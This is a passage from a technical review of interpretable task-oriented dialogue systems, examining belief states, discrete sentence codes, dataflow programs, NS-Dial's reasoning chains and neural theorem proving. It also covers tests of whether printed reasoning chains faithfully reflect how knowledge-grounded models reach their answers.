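They also measured how consistent language models' text is by blanking out the slot values in 950 MultiWOZ dialogues and asking four models to fill the gaps from a KB. GPT-4o and o1 produced a fully consistent dialogue only 14% of the time, and got 41% and 42% of the individual gaps right. Counts caused the most trouble. Without the rule requiring counts in the dialogue to match the KB, the share of consistent dialogues rose to 21%.

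The 14% result shows that fluent models could fail badly at keeping values consistent without a record, but it doesn't measure how often a current booking system makes errors. The models had to fill in the user's half of the conversation too, so they had no definite request to follow. Each dialogue had about ten gaps on average, and one error made the whole dialogue count as wrong. The solver's own results include valid fillings for only 744 of the 950 dialogues, so a perfect score may not have been possible. Both models also date from 2024.

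Failed searches are a likely source of contradictions in practice. Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026) report in *When the Database Fails* that language models often invent venues or booking confirmations when a database call fails or returns nothing. They tested prompts on six families of open-weight models. One of the prompts explicitly states the database's status, which does in words roughly what k(t) does in Sequicity.

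*State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) describes two further errors. A system may apologise for lacking something it has, or it may say both that it can and that it can't meet the same requirement. In the paper's remedy, a separate language-model call extracts the requested slots, and ordinary code then compares them with the live data. The comparison always gives the same result for the same slots and data, but the paper acknowledges that the extraction may still be wrong and the final wording may still be inconsistent.

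### Codes that the network works out for itself

Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018) wanted readable steps without the hand labelling that belief states require. Their system, described in *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*, assigns each sentence a short code, such as 1-4-2 for "How are you?". Three positions with five possible values each allow 125 codes.

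One network, the recogniser, turns a sentence into a code. A second network uses only that code to reconstruct the sentence, in the version called DI-VAE, or to predict the sentences before and after it, in DI-VST. A code that carries no information doesn't help with either task, so training should push the recogniser towards informative codes.

The usual training objective for this kind of network, a variational autoencoder, works against that. For a sentence x and a code z, the network maximises

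E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second, a measure of distance between probability distributions, penalises the recogniser when its probabilities for a sentence depart from a default p(z), under which all codes are equally likely. Zhao and colleagues show that, averaged over the dataset, this penalty equals

I(Z, X) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where I(Z, X) is the mutual information, or how much the code reveals about the sentence. The standard objective therefore punishes codes for being informative, and the second network often learns to ignore them. The researchers removed I(Z, X) from the penalty. What remains only encourages the system to use all codes about equally often across the dataset. On a standard collection of written English, mutual information rose from 0.286 to 1.18.

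To produce a reply, another network predicts a code from the conversation, and a decoder generates a sentence from both. In training, the recogniser receives only the sentence, not the conversation, because a code whose meaning changed with the context would be very hard to read.

Do the codes match categories that people use? The researchers compared them with human labels, such as dialogue acts (question, statement and so on), using a measure called homogeneity. Its standard definition is

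homogeneity = 1 − H(label | code) / H(label)

H(label) is the entropy of the labels, or the uncertainty about a sentence's label before seeing its code, and H(label | code) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Homogeneity is 1 if all the sentences in each code share a label, and 0 if knowing the code does not reduce the uncertainty. For example, there might be two equally common labels and two equally common codes, with three quarters of each code's sentences sharing a label. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.81 bits out of 1, so homogeneity is only 0.19.

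| Human labels | DI-VAE | DI-VST |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls (Switchboard), 42 dialogue acts | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Phone calls, topic | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Everyday chat (Daily Dialog), 5 dialogue acts | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Everyday chat, emotion | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The codes clearly carry some information about dialogue acts but very little about topic or emotion. Homogeneity is a lenient measure because it doesn't penalise spreading one label over many codes. A system that gave every sentence its own code would score a perfect 1. The score of 0.34 for dialogue acts is therefore unimpressive, given that up to 125 codes were available for only five acts.

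SMD has no such labels, so two experts read five sentences from each code and gave the code a name, such as "ask schedule info". Crowd workers then judged whether other sentences with the same code fitted the name. The sentences fitted in 71.3% of cases for DI-VAE and 74.9% for DI-VST, so a developer who read the names in a log would be misled about a quarter of the time.

The codes control the type of reply but not the facts in it. On SMD, the recogniser recovered the intended code from the system's replies over 90% of the time for both versions. But when asked "Where does my friend live?", the DI-VAE system chose a code that the experts had named "give loc info" and generated two replies from it, one giving an address for Tom and another giving the distance to a Comfort Inn. Both fit the code because they give a location, but the second is unrelated to the question. A belief state has nearly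 the opposite weakness, because it specifies the facts to search for but not the type of reply.

*Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models* (2018) extends the approach by learning discrete states for what the system has understood from the user as well as for how it responds, though someone still has to work out what each state means.

### Requests as programs

A list of slots and values is also a poor fit for many requests. It can't easily represent "the day after that" or "the same question, but for next year". Andreas, Bufe and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis*, represent each request as a small program instead. For "When is the next retreat?", their system writes:

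```
start(findEvent(EventSpec(name='retreat', start=after(now()))))
```

Read from the inside out, this expression describes a future event called "retreat", finds it in the calendar and gets its start time. Each function call becomes a node in a graph, linked to its inputs and its result. The graph persists for the rest of the conversation.

If the user next asks, "What day of the week is that?", the program is just `dayOfWeek(refer())`. The `refer` function searches the graph for the most relevant earlier node, in this case the start time. The user may then ask, "What about in 2021?", which becomes:

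```
revise(new=DateTimeSpec(year=2021),
       oldLoc=Constraint[DateTimeSpec](),
       rootLoc=RoleConstraint(output))
```

The system copies the last computation, replaces `after(now())` with 2021, and runs the copy. The answer is again a day of the week, although the user didn't repeat that part. The original computation remains in the graph, so a developer can see what changed. A belief state would have recorded year = 2021 but not which question the user was asking again.

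Errors become part of the graph too. If a user asks about February 30, the node that builds the date returns an exception, and the nodes that depend on it never run. The system can then tell the user that the date doesn't exist, and the user can replace the whole date ("I meant February 28") or only the month ("I meant March").

Once the program exists, ordinary code determines the result. A hand-written rule even chooses what "that" refers to, favouring nodes a few steps away from the previous request. Only the neural network that translates the user's words into a program is opaque. It learned from annotated examples to turn "next" into `after(now())`, and the graph doesn't show why it did so in a given case.

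That translation often went wrong. On SMCalFlow, a dataset of 41,517 dialogues about calendars, weather, places and people, the network produced exactly the right program on 66.5% of test turns. Accuracy fell to 60.6% without `refer` and `revise`, when the network had to write out every computation in full. On turns that referred back to something earlier, accuracy was 57.4% with the two functions and 46.5% without them. On MultiWOZ, where such references are simpler, joint goal accuracy was 46.7% with or without them.

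Exact matching is a strict test. When two more annotators reviewed the test set, they left only 75% of the human-written programs unchanged. Of 100 mismatches that the researchers examined by hand, 15 were acceptable alternatives. Others were errors that were easy to see in the program: 21 omitted a step, such as a search condition, and seven contained something the user had never mentioned. A developer who finds a condition missing knows which part of the system to fix.

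A customer would learn much less from reading the program. The median message in SMCalFlow has eight words, and the median program has 40 function calls. Lipton's warning about unwieldy lists of rules applies here. In *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design*, Meron (2022) proposed simpler annotations and released a basic implementation, which was useful because Microsoft had been unable to release all of its own code. *Dataflow Dialogue Generation* (Meron and Guimarães, 2023) added a simulated user so that the system could generate both sides of a MultiWOZ conversation.

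Dataflow ties the reply more closely to the record, but a learned model still writes the final sentence. The model's input includes the part of the graph around the result, which contains the correct start time, but nothing in the design forces the model to state that time correctly. Andreas and colleagues scored the programs, not the replies, so their accuracy figures do not measure whether the replies are correct.

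## How does a neuro-symbolic system justify an answer with a reasoning chain?

A belief state or a dataflow program records what the user wants, but not why Cityroom counts as a hotel in Leichhardt, which takes three triples to establish. NS-Dial is designed to make that reasoning readable. It generates several facts that would answer the request, such as [Cityroom, Located_in, Leichhardt], and then tries to support each one with triples from the KB. Yang and colleagues call the generated facts hypotheses and the supporting triples a reasoning chain.

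Earlier neuro-symbolic systems mostly wrote a single program and followed it. Yang and colleagues expected this to work badly for lookups with several steps, because an early mistake makes the later steps wrong too. For example, if the program wrongly starts from the Gonville Hotel, every later step describes the wrong hotel. NS-Dial instead keeps five hypotheses and chooses between them only after checking their support.

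### Proposing five answers

NS-Dial reads the conversation with BERT, a pre-trained language model, and writes its reply one word at a time. Before each word, it summarises the conversation and the reply so far in a vector. A component called the hypothesis generator uses this vector to make three predictions:

- It picks a template, which is a triple with one part missing. A request for a hotel needs a missing subject, and a question about price needs a missing object. In the remaining template, the relation is missing.
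- It fills in the two known parts. Here these are Located_in and Leichhardt, which gives [?, Located_in, Leichhardt].
- It scores every entity and relation in the KB as a candidate for the gap and keeps the five with the highest scores.

The result is five complete triples, including [Cityroom, Located_in, Leichhardt] and [Gonville_Hotel, Located_in, Leichhardt]. The generator scores each candidate separately, between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues first considered probabilities that add up to one, but these were concentrated on a single candidate and barely distinguished the others.

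The five hypotheses differ only in the candidate hotel. The generator picks the template, the relation and the known entity once, so if it writes Stars instead of Located_in, all five are wrong. Checking several hypotheses therefore protects the system against a bad first guess at the hotel, but not against misreading the request.

Picking a template also creates a problem for training, which must trace errors in the reply back through this step. The choice stays the same until another template scores higher, then switches all at once, so there is no signal showing which way to adjust the network.

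NS-Dial uses a method called Gumbel-Softmax to get round this. It adds random noise gᵢ to the score sᵢ of each option, divides by a number τ called the temperature, and converts the results into weights that sum to one:

yᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

If the three templates score 2, 1 and 0, then without noise, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a blend that is hard to read. At 0.1, the value used in NS-Dial, the leading template gets more than 0.9999. A developer can read that as a definite choice, and errors can still be traced back through the formula during training. The noise makes the system try other options during training. Yang and colleagues also tried making hard choices and rewarding those that led to the right entities, but this worked less well.

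### Splitting a hypothesis into facts

The second component, the reasoning engine, receives each hypothesis and tries to break it into smaller claims. It splits a triple [H, R, T] into two triples that share a new entity Z, called the bridge:

[H, R₁, Z] and [Z, R₂, T]

Two complete triples would normally require six predictions. Because the new triples inherit H and T and share Z, the engine has to predict only the bridge and the two relations. It then splits the new triples in the same way until it reaches a set depth. For Cityroom, a good tree would look like this:

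```
[Cityroom, Located_in, Leichhardt]
├── [Cityroom, Next_to, Palm_Lawn]
└── [Palm_Lawn, Located_in, Leichhardt]
    ├── [Palm_Lawn, Located_in, Chadstone]
    └── [Chadstone, Located_in, Leichhardt]
```

The triples at the ends of the branches are the leaves, and they form the reasoning chain when read from top to bottom. If the engine split every triple equally often, it would produce two, four or eight leaves, so one branch has to stop early to give a chain of three.

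A small network uses the vectors for H, R and T to predict a vector for each bridge. The system converts this vector into a word by finding the KB entity with the nearest vector. The system uses the KB's facts only after the prediction, when the engine measures how well the leaves match them.

### What came from theorem proving

Yang and colleagues adapted this engine from the Neural Theorem Prover, which Rocktäschel and Riedel built to infer missing facts in a KB (*End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, 2017). The prover builds on Prolog, a logic programming language that starts from the claim it has to prove, finds a rule that would establish it, and turns the rule's conditions into new claims to prove. For example, a rule might state that X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is a parent of Y. To find Bart's grandfather, Prolog looks for a parent of Bart and then for that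 parent's father. If the KB has Homer as Bart's parent and Abe as Homer's father, the answer is Abe.

Prolog needs exact matches, so it can't use a rule about "grandfatherOf" to answer a question about "grandpaOf". Rocktäschel and Riedel instead represented symbols as vectors and compared those. The similarity of two symbols is exp(−distance), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. A proof's score is the lowest similarity among its matches, and a claim gets the score of its highest-scoring proof.

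Their prover can also learn rules. A researcher supplies an outline, such as "X is related to Y if X is related to Z and Z is related to Y", and training fills in the three relations. From a KB of 244 countries, the prover learned these two rules, among others:

- X is located in Y if X is located in Z and Z is located in Y (confidence 0.90).
- X is located in Y if X is a neighbour of Z and Z is located in Y (confidence 0.63).

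Together they are almost exactly what the Leichhardt request needs. Rocktäschel and Riedel note that the rule about neighbours doesn't always hold, because neighbouring countries may belong to different regions. Similarly, a hotel next to Palm Lawn may be in a different area.

Soft matching increases the computation needed for proofs. Prolog can abandon a proof as soon as two symbols differ, but in a neural prover almost any two symbols match a little, so the network has to represent every possible proof up to its depth limit. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, note that this quickly becomes infeasible even for small knowledge bases, so they kept only the highest-scoring proofs. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) introduces a trained function that takes a claim and produces the smaller claims needed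 to prove it, which avoids trying every rule.

NS-Dial's engine works much like that function. It also proves a claim by splitting it, uses the exponential similarity, and scores a chain by its weakest match. But it has no general rules like "neighbours are in the same region", which a Neural Theorem Prover can print once for an auditor to accept or reject. NS-Dial prints a separate chain for each hotel, such as Cityroom, so the auditor has to infer from many chains what the system assumes about neighbours.

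Yang and colleagues rejected the obvious alternative, searching the KB for a path from Cityroom to Leichhardt, for two reasons. A separate search would prevent them from training the lookup together with the rest of the system, and they calculated that the number of paths grows steeply with their length. The number of paths is a weak objection here, because the KBs attached to the dialogues have about 60 nodes on average, and a search that never visits the same node twice would finish almost at once. Training is a better reason, because a search also needs a way to pick out the relevant paths. For example, two hotels with three stars are connected through the number 3, but that connection is irrelevant to where they are.

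### Working out the belief score

The engine gives each hypothesis a belief score α, based on how close its leaves are to facts in the KB:

α = minᵢ maxⱼ exp(−d(leafᵢ, factⱼ))

Here d is the ordinary distance between the vector for a leaf and the vector for a KB triple. For each leaf, the engine finds the most similar fact in the KB. It then takes the lowest of these similarities as the score for the whole chain.

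The table works this out for two hypotheses with two leaves each, using invented distances.

| Hypothesis | Distance from each leaf to its nearest fact | Similarities | Belief score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [Cityroom, Located_in, Leichhardt] | 0 and 0.9 | 1.00 and 0.41 | 0.41 |
| [Gonville_Hotel, Located_in, Leichhardt] | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.61 | 0.61 |

The engine scores each hypothesis by its worst-matching leaf, so the Gonville Hotel wins. Neither of its leaves is in the KB, but both are closer matches than Cityroom's weaker leaf. Cityroom's other leaf is an exact KB fact, which doesn't raise its score. If the engine multiplied the similarities instead, the two hypotheses would tie at 0.41.

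A score of 1 means every leaf exactly matches a fact in the KB. A hypothesis with a lower score can still be chosen if the competing hypotheses score even lower, so a developer needs to check the score as well as the chain.

Yang and colleagues published the scores from one successful case, in which a user wants a theatre in the Springfield district:

| Hypothesis | Belief score |
|---|---|
| [Oakland, located_in, Springfield] | 1.00 |
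| [Vaudeville, located_in, Springfield] | 0.17 |
| [Shipping_News, located_in, Springfield] | 0.15 |
| [Brown_Eyes, located_in, Springfield] | 0.13 |
| [Coburg, located_in, Springfield] | 0.04 |

The system recommended Oakland, supported by a chain of two triples. This list shows which other options the system considered and how it rated them, information that attention weights don't provide. It also shows that the generator can produce poor candidates. *The Shipping News* is a film, and the KB for this example came partly from a film database, so that candidate is probably not a theatre.

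### From belief score to reply

NS-Dial still has to decide, at every word, whether to name something from the KB or write an ordinary word. It calculates a number between 0 and 1, p, and uses it to mix two sets of scores:

P(word) = p × P_vocabulary(word) + (1 − p) × P_KB(word)

P_vocabulary comes from the part of the network that writes ordinary language. For P_KB, the system takes the candidate from each hypothesis and uses its belief score as the probability. These scores are probabilities only in a loose sense, since the Springfield scores add up to 1.49, not 1.

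Suppose p is 0.1 at the start of the reply to the Leichhardt request. With the belief scores worked out above, the Gonville Hotel gets 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.55 and Cityroom gets 0.9 × 0.41 = 0.37. If the most likely ordinary word is "there", with a probability of 0.5, it gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The system therefore begins with "Gonville Hotel". At the next word, p might rise to 0.95. If "is" has a probability of 0.8 in the vocabulary, it then gets 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the system chooses it by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues call this mixing a soft switch because both sources always contribute something.

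Training uses only the conversations and their KBs. One part of the training objective rewards the system for producing the next word of the human reply. The other rewards the hypothesis generator for giving a high score to a KB entity when that entity is the next word. Nobody labels the correct relation, bridge or chain. This saves a lot of annotation, but the engine learns its chains only from whether they help produce the right word.

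### Results in 2022

Yang and colleagues compared NS-Dial with Mem2Seq, GLMP and two newer networks that reason implicitly, GraphDialog and DF-Net. GraphDialog adds information about the grammatical structure of sentences, and DF-Net separates what all domains share from what is specific to each. The table shows Entity F1 on the standard datasets and on new versions in which far fewer entities occur in both the training and test data.

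| Dataset | GLMP | GraphDialog | DF-Net | NS-Dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMD | 60.7 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| SMD, fewer shared entities | 55.3 | 55.7 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| MultiWOZ | 32.4 | 34.1 | 35.1 | 37.2 |
| MultiWOZ, fewer shared entities | 23.9 | 25.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |

NS-Dial beat DF-Net by about two points on both standard datasets. BLEU also rose, from 14.4 to 15.6 on SMD and from 9.4 to 10.6 on MultiWOZ. The readable steps came without a loss in performance, but they may not be the reason for the gain, since NS-Dial falls behind DF-Net when an ordinary recurrent network replaces BERT.

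NS-Dial also wasn't clearly the best system of its time. The survey by Qin and colleagues lists GraphMemDialog, a 2021 network not included in the comparison, at 64.5 on SMD and 40.2 on MultiWOZ.

Longer chains made little difference on these datasets. In a published example with a depth limit of 3, the chain has four triples, so with a limit of 1 the system presumably compares the whole hypothesis directly with the KB, without breaking it down. That version scored 63.8 on SMD and 36.5 on MultiWOZ, ahead of DF-Net. Raising the limit to 3 added 0.7 on each dataset, and raising it to 5 lowered the scores to 63.5 and 36.2. This is unsurprising because most requests in SMD and MultiWOZ need only one or two triples.

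The results are more impressive when the training and test data share fewer entities. In standard MultiWOZ, 78% of entities occur in both, so a network can do well partly by memorizing popular restaurants. Yang and colleagues reduced the overlap from 78% to 30% in MultiWOZ and from 15.3% to 2% in SMD. On MultiWOZ, this lowered DF-Net's score by 8.6 points and NS-Dial's by 4.4, which tripled the gap between them.

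This is what one would hope for from a system that checks its answers against the KB. The new versions also have about a fifth less training data, with frequent entities placed in the training set and rare ones in the test set. These changes affected every system, so they don't explain why NS-Dial lost less. BERT might be part of the explanation, since it had already learned from a lot of other text.

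The standard datasets rarely need long reasoning chains, so Yang and colleagues generated one that does. They wrote 18 types of question and answer about films, hotels and restaurants, filled them with names from existing KBs, and added layers of locations. For example, Love Lodge is next to Lincoln Park, which is within Waverley District, which is in Grattan County. The Leichhardt conversation comes from this dataset. The table gives Entity F1 for hotels.

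| Triples needed for the answer | DF-Net | NS-Dial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| 3 or more | 76.8 | 87.8 |

The gap widens from 5.7 points to 11.0 as the chains get longer, with a similar pattern for films and restaurants. These are the clearest results in favour of the design, but they come from templates that the system's designers wrote. Chains of places inside other places suit an engine that inserts a bridge between two entities. Real users also ask for the cheapest hotel, or one not near the station, and a chain of triples has no obvious way to express either request.

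Finally, crowd workers rated replies to 300 dialogue samples from 1 to 5. NS-Dial scored 4.41 for correctness, against 4.16 for DF-Net and 4.83 for the human replies. It scored 4.28 for fluency, against DF-Net's 4.25, and 3.59 for humanlikeness, against 3.54. The workers judged only the replies, and nobody asked them whether the chains were understandable or whether seeing a chain helped them decide when to trust an answer, although this was the system's main purpose.

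### Finding the step that failed

The benefit to developers is easier to see. Yang and colleagues examined 100 dialogues from each standard test set and sorted the errors into four types, one for each of the generator's three predictions and one for the belief score. They don't report how common each type was. The table gives their examples, all from the in-car assistant.

| Request | One of the hypotheses | Reply | What went wrong |
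|---|---|---|---|
| Find a nearby shopping mall | [home, address, midtown_shopping_center] | Midtown Shopping Center, 3 miles away | Wrong template |
| What time is dinner tonight? | [dinner, traffic_info, 11pm] | 11 pm (should be 5 pm) | Wrong relation |
| What time is my doctor's appointment? | [doctor_appointment, date, Thursday] | Thursday (should be Friday at 11 am) | Friday was not among the five candidates |
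| Where is home? | [home, address, 819_alma_st] | 819 Alma Street (should be 56 Cadwell Street) | Wrong hypothesis scored highest |

In Mem2Seq, the three wrong answers would look alike, since the pointer would have copied the wrong word each time. With NS-Dial, the developer can see that the dinner question failed because the system looked up traffic information, and that the appointment question failed because the right day never reached the reasoning engine. These problems need different repairs, since more candidates might help with the appointment question but would not help with the dinner question.

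For "Where is home?", the generator chose the right template, the right relation and a list of candidates that included the right address, but the reasoning engine then scored the wrong address 0.78 and the right one 0.41.

By the belief score formula, a score of 0.41 means that the worst leaf was about 0.89 away from the nearest fact in the KB. But the human assistant had found 56 Cadwell Street somewhere, so the KB presumably contained [home, address, 56_cadwell_street]. If so, comparing the whole hypothesis with the KB would have given a distance of 0 and a perfect score. The engine probably lost the right answer by splitting the hypothesis unnecessarily. A developer could test this by checking every hypothesis against the KB before sending it to the engine.

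In the shopping mall example, the hypotheses make no sense because they concern the address of the user's home, yet the reply names the same mall at the same distance as the human reply. Someone who looked only at Entity F1 would not notice a problem, but a customer who saw the hypotheses next to the correct answer would have good reason to doubt that they led to it.

In another dialogue, the user asks for a nearby parking garage and the system offers 5671 Barringer Street. All five hypotheses are about things one mile away, including a pizza restaurant and the user's home. Some of these hypotheses may well be true, but the belief score measures whether the KB supports a hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis answers the question, so an irrelevant hypothesis can still score highest.

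### Later designs

Systems without reasoning chains soon overtook NS-Dial on Entity F1. By 2023, the MAKER system had reached 71.3 on SMD and 54.7 on MultiWOZ. *Synergizing In-context Learning with Hints for End-to-end Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Saley, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 72.99 and 54.99 with GPT-4. Small trained models gave GPT-4 hints about how long the reply should be, which kinds of entity it should mention and whether to end the conversation.

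GPT-4 with a few examples but no hints scored only 63.57 and 36.47, slightly below NS-Dial. Its response style had a lot to do with this. When a user asked whether there were any British restaurants in town, GPT-4 listed two with their addresses, while the human clerk had asked which part of town the user preferred. Entity F1 counts the extra names as errors. The same example shows why justifications would be useful from the stronger systems too, since MAKER told this user there were no British restaurants when the KB listed at least six.

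*Towards Large-Scale Interpretable Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Dialogue Systems* (Tuan, Beygi and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffKG, a readable lookup that stays closer to the stored facts than NS-Dial, which was published the same year. DiffKG predicts a sequence of relations from the conversation and follows them through the KB from a starting entity. If the KB also stored each triple in reverse, DiffKG could start at Leichhardt, go to Chadstone, then Palm Lawn, and end at Cityroom. Each step follows triples in the KB, so the path can't contain an invented fact. An extra relation links every entity to itself, which lets a short path fill a fixed number of steps.

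DiffKG also works with much larger knowledge bases. Tuan and colleagues ran it on one with about 1.2 million triples, whereas those in the NS-Dial experiments have a few dozen entities. Its reasoning paths are not fully interpretable, although Tuan and colleagues call them "fully-interpretable". At each step the network gives some weight to every relation, so a printed path shows only the strongest ones. For tasks such as picking the nearest mall, DiffKG uses a learned operation that has no readable form.

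Other researchers moved the reasoning out of the network altogether. Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*, use a language model only to translate the user's words into logical statements. A conventional logic program then draws the conclusions and can print its proof. (They call their framework STAR, but it has nothing to do with the flow-chart dataset.) For the Leichhardt request, a programmer could write three rules, in which ":-" means "if":

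```
in_area(X, Y) :- located_in(X, Y).
in_area(X, Y) :- located_in(X, Z), in_area(Z, Y).
in_area(X, Y) :- next_to(X, Z), in_area(Z, Y).
```

With the four triples from the KB, these rules prove that Cityroom is in Leichhardt and fail to prove it for the Gonville Hotel. The proof uses only stored facts and written rules, without distances or belief scores. The doubtful assumption about neighbours is now in the third line, where anyone who disagrees can delete it. However, somebody has to write the rules for each domain, which NS-Dial was designed to avoid.

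Rajasekharan and colleagues tested the approach on questions about everyday physics, such as what follows from a toy car rolling further on wood than on carpet. A small version of GPT-3 answered 63.5% correctly on its own and 85.2% when it only translated and the logic program did the reasoning. The largest version scored 90.5% either way, so for a capable model the approach added a readable proof but did not improve accuracy. Some of the remaining errors were easy to diagnose, such as one where the model had written "smoke" as a property but the rules included only "heat".

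They also built a restaurant concierge. GPT-3 on its own sometimes changed a restaurant's details during the conversation, while the combined system took its suggestions from the database. Chiu, Zhao and colleagues divide the work similarly in *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue*, combining a symbolic planner with a language model that translates messages into executable code.

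The weak point of these designs is the translation. *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) develops the concierge further. In an initial test, GPT-3.5 translated correctly between restaurant descriptions and logical statements in 89.33% of 500 examples. In a sample conversation with the finished system, which uses GPT-4, the user says, "I can try any food except curry." The model translates this as a requirement that the food be neither Indian nor Thai, and the system then recommends an American restaurant. This fits the translated request, but the translation would also exclude a tandoori grill and allow a Japanese curry house. A proof that starts from the translated statements would not reveal either mistake.

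## Does the reasoning chain show how the answer was reached?

A proof printed by a logic program shows the steps the program took, even if the input was mistranslated before the program ran. It is less certain that NS-Dial's reasoning chain shows how the system reached its answer, because a neural network composes the steps.

### How the chain connects to the reply

NS-Dial's reasoning affects the reply. The belief score of each hypothesis feeds directly into the word probabilities, so if the reasoning engine lowered Cityroom's score far enough, the system would name another hotel. A separate network that wrote justifications for finished replies would not affect them.

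The words in the printed chain are less closely connected to the reply. The engine computes the belief score from the vectors it predicts, but the chain printed by Yang and colleagues shows only the KB word nearest to each vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Palm_Lawn has the vector (1, 0) and Chadstone has (0, 1), and that the engine predicts a bridge at (0.6, 0.5). This is 0.64 away from Palm_Lawn and 0.78 away from Chadstone, so the chain shows [Cityroom, Next_to, Palm_Lawn]. A developer would take that for an exact match with a stored fact, but the similarity is only 0.53 even if the rest of the triple matches exactly.

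Each word in the printed triple comes from the KB, but the triple itself may not be a stored fact. The average KB in SMD has 63.5 entities and 5.5 relations, which can combine into about 22,000 triples. A belief score of 1, like Oakland's, means that every leaf matches a stored fact. With a lower score, someone has to look up each triple in the KB. A short script could do this for a whole test set, but Yang and colleagues published individual chains, not a count of how many consist entirely of stored facts.

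Even a chain of stored facts may fail to prove its hypothesis. The belief score compares the leaves with the KB but doesn't test whether the relations in the leaves together imply the relation in the hypothesis. The three facts that support [Cityroom, Located_in, Leichhardt] could therefore also give [Cityroom, Next_to, Leichhardt] a score of 1, although a hotel in the middle of a district is not next to it. The engine receives the hypothesis's relation as an input, so it could learn to avoid such chains. But training does little to encourage this, because the two training objectives reward only the right next word and the right candidate entity, so an invalid chain that raises the right hotel's score is rewarded as much as a valid one.

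The chain also leaves out the first part of the decision. Before the engine starts, the hypothesis generator chooses the relation and cuts the candidates from about 64 entities to five. It ranks the entities by multiplying vectors, much as Mem2Seq does, and gives no reason for excluding any of them. If the Gonville Hotel came sixth, a customer who asked why it was left out would get no answer.

### The chain for Golden_House

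One of the published examples answers the request "Can you recommend me a restaurant near Palm_Beach?" The system recommends Golden_House, which is correct, and prints this chain:

- [Golden_House, Next_to, Preston_Market]
- [Preston_Market, Located_in, Williamstown]
- [Williamstown, Located_in, Herb_Garden]
- [Herb_Garden, Located_in, Palm_Beach]

The third triple places what sounds like a town inside a herb garden. The KB may contain this fact, in which case the engine used it properly and the data are wrong. Or the engine may have composed the triple from vectors that happened to be close. The printed chain would look the same in both cases. Yang and colleagues present the example as a success, and it counts as one under Entity F1.

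A four-step chain is also unusually long, since Yang and colleagues note that most requests in existing datasets need only one or two steps. If the engine splits every triple until it reaches the depth limit of 3, it always produces four leaves, so the length of this chain may reflect the limit more than the question. The Oakland chain has only two triples, so the length can vary, but the description of the engine gives no rule for stopping early.

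The dataset that Yang and colleagues generated would allow a proper test. They sorted its questions by the number of facts needed to answer them, so they presumably know the correct chain for each question and could count how often the printed chain matches it.

### How much the chain contributes

Yang and colleagues also tested NS-Dial without its reasoning engine, using the generator's own scores for the candidates. The table compares this version's Entity F1 with that of two versions that have the engine.

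| Version | SMD | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning engine | 59.4 | 30.5 |
| Engine with a depth limit of 1 | 63.8 | 36.5 |
| Engine with a depth limit of 3 | 64.5 | 37.2 |

The engine clearly helps, since NS-Dial falls behind GLMP on both datasets without it. But the generator alone reaches 92% of the full system's score on SMD and 82% on MultiWOZ, so many of the chains probably accompany answers that the generator would have produced anyway.

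Multi-step chains don't seem to provide most of the engine's benefit either. If a depth limit of 1 means comparing the whole hypothesis with the KB, as the published trees suggest, that comparison accounts for 4.4 of the 5.1 points gained on SMD and 6.0 of the 6.7 on MultiWOZ. The engine would then work mainly as an approximate lookup on these datasets. The chains may matter more on the generated dataset, where answers need more steps, but Yang and colleagues did not report results there for a version without the engine.

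Removing a component can show that the component helps, but not that the steps it prints explain a particular answer. A more direct test would be to delete [Palm_Lawn, Located_in, Chadstone] from the KB and check whether Cityroom's score falls more than it does after deleting an irrelevant fact.

### Scrambling the facts

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports a large-scale test of this kind on systems that answer questions and recommend films or music. These systems use a knowledge graph, which is a KB viewed as a network, with entities as points and facts as the links between them. The researchers trained each system on the original graph, froze the system, altered every link in the graph and tested the system again. If the system used the facts as a person would, its performance should have dropped.

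The table shows results for two systems. MHGRN answers multiple-choice questions from the CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA datasets, and its scores are percentages of correct answers. RippleNet recommends films from MovieLens, and its score is how often, as a percentage, it ranks a film the user chose above one the user did not.

| Graph used in the test | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA | RippleNet, MovieLens |
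|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 | 97.5 |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4 | 67.3 | 97.5 |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 52.2 | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| Links moved to other entities | 52.2 | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 | 90.2 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 | 97.3 |
| No graph at all (separate model) | 53.4 | 62.0 | 91.3 |

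On OpenBookQA, MHGRN did almost as well with ten links as with the whole graph. When the researchers replaced the graph's entire contribution with zeros, it still scored 66.4. Most of its advantage over a model without a graph therefore can't come from graph facts used during the test. Training with a graph may have improved the part of the system that processes text.

RippleNet's score falls when links in the graph are moved or removed, so it does use the graph. But swapping the relations makes no difference, so it seems to use which items are connected and ignore how they are connected. If it explained a recommendation by saying that two films share a director, the recommendation might depend on the link between the films but not on the link being a shared director.

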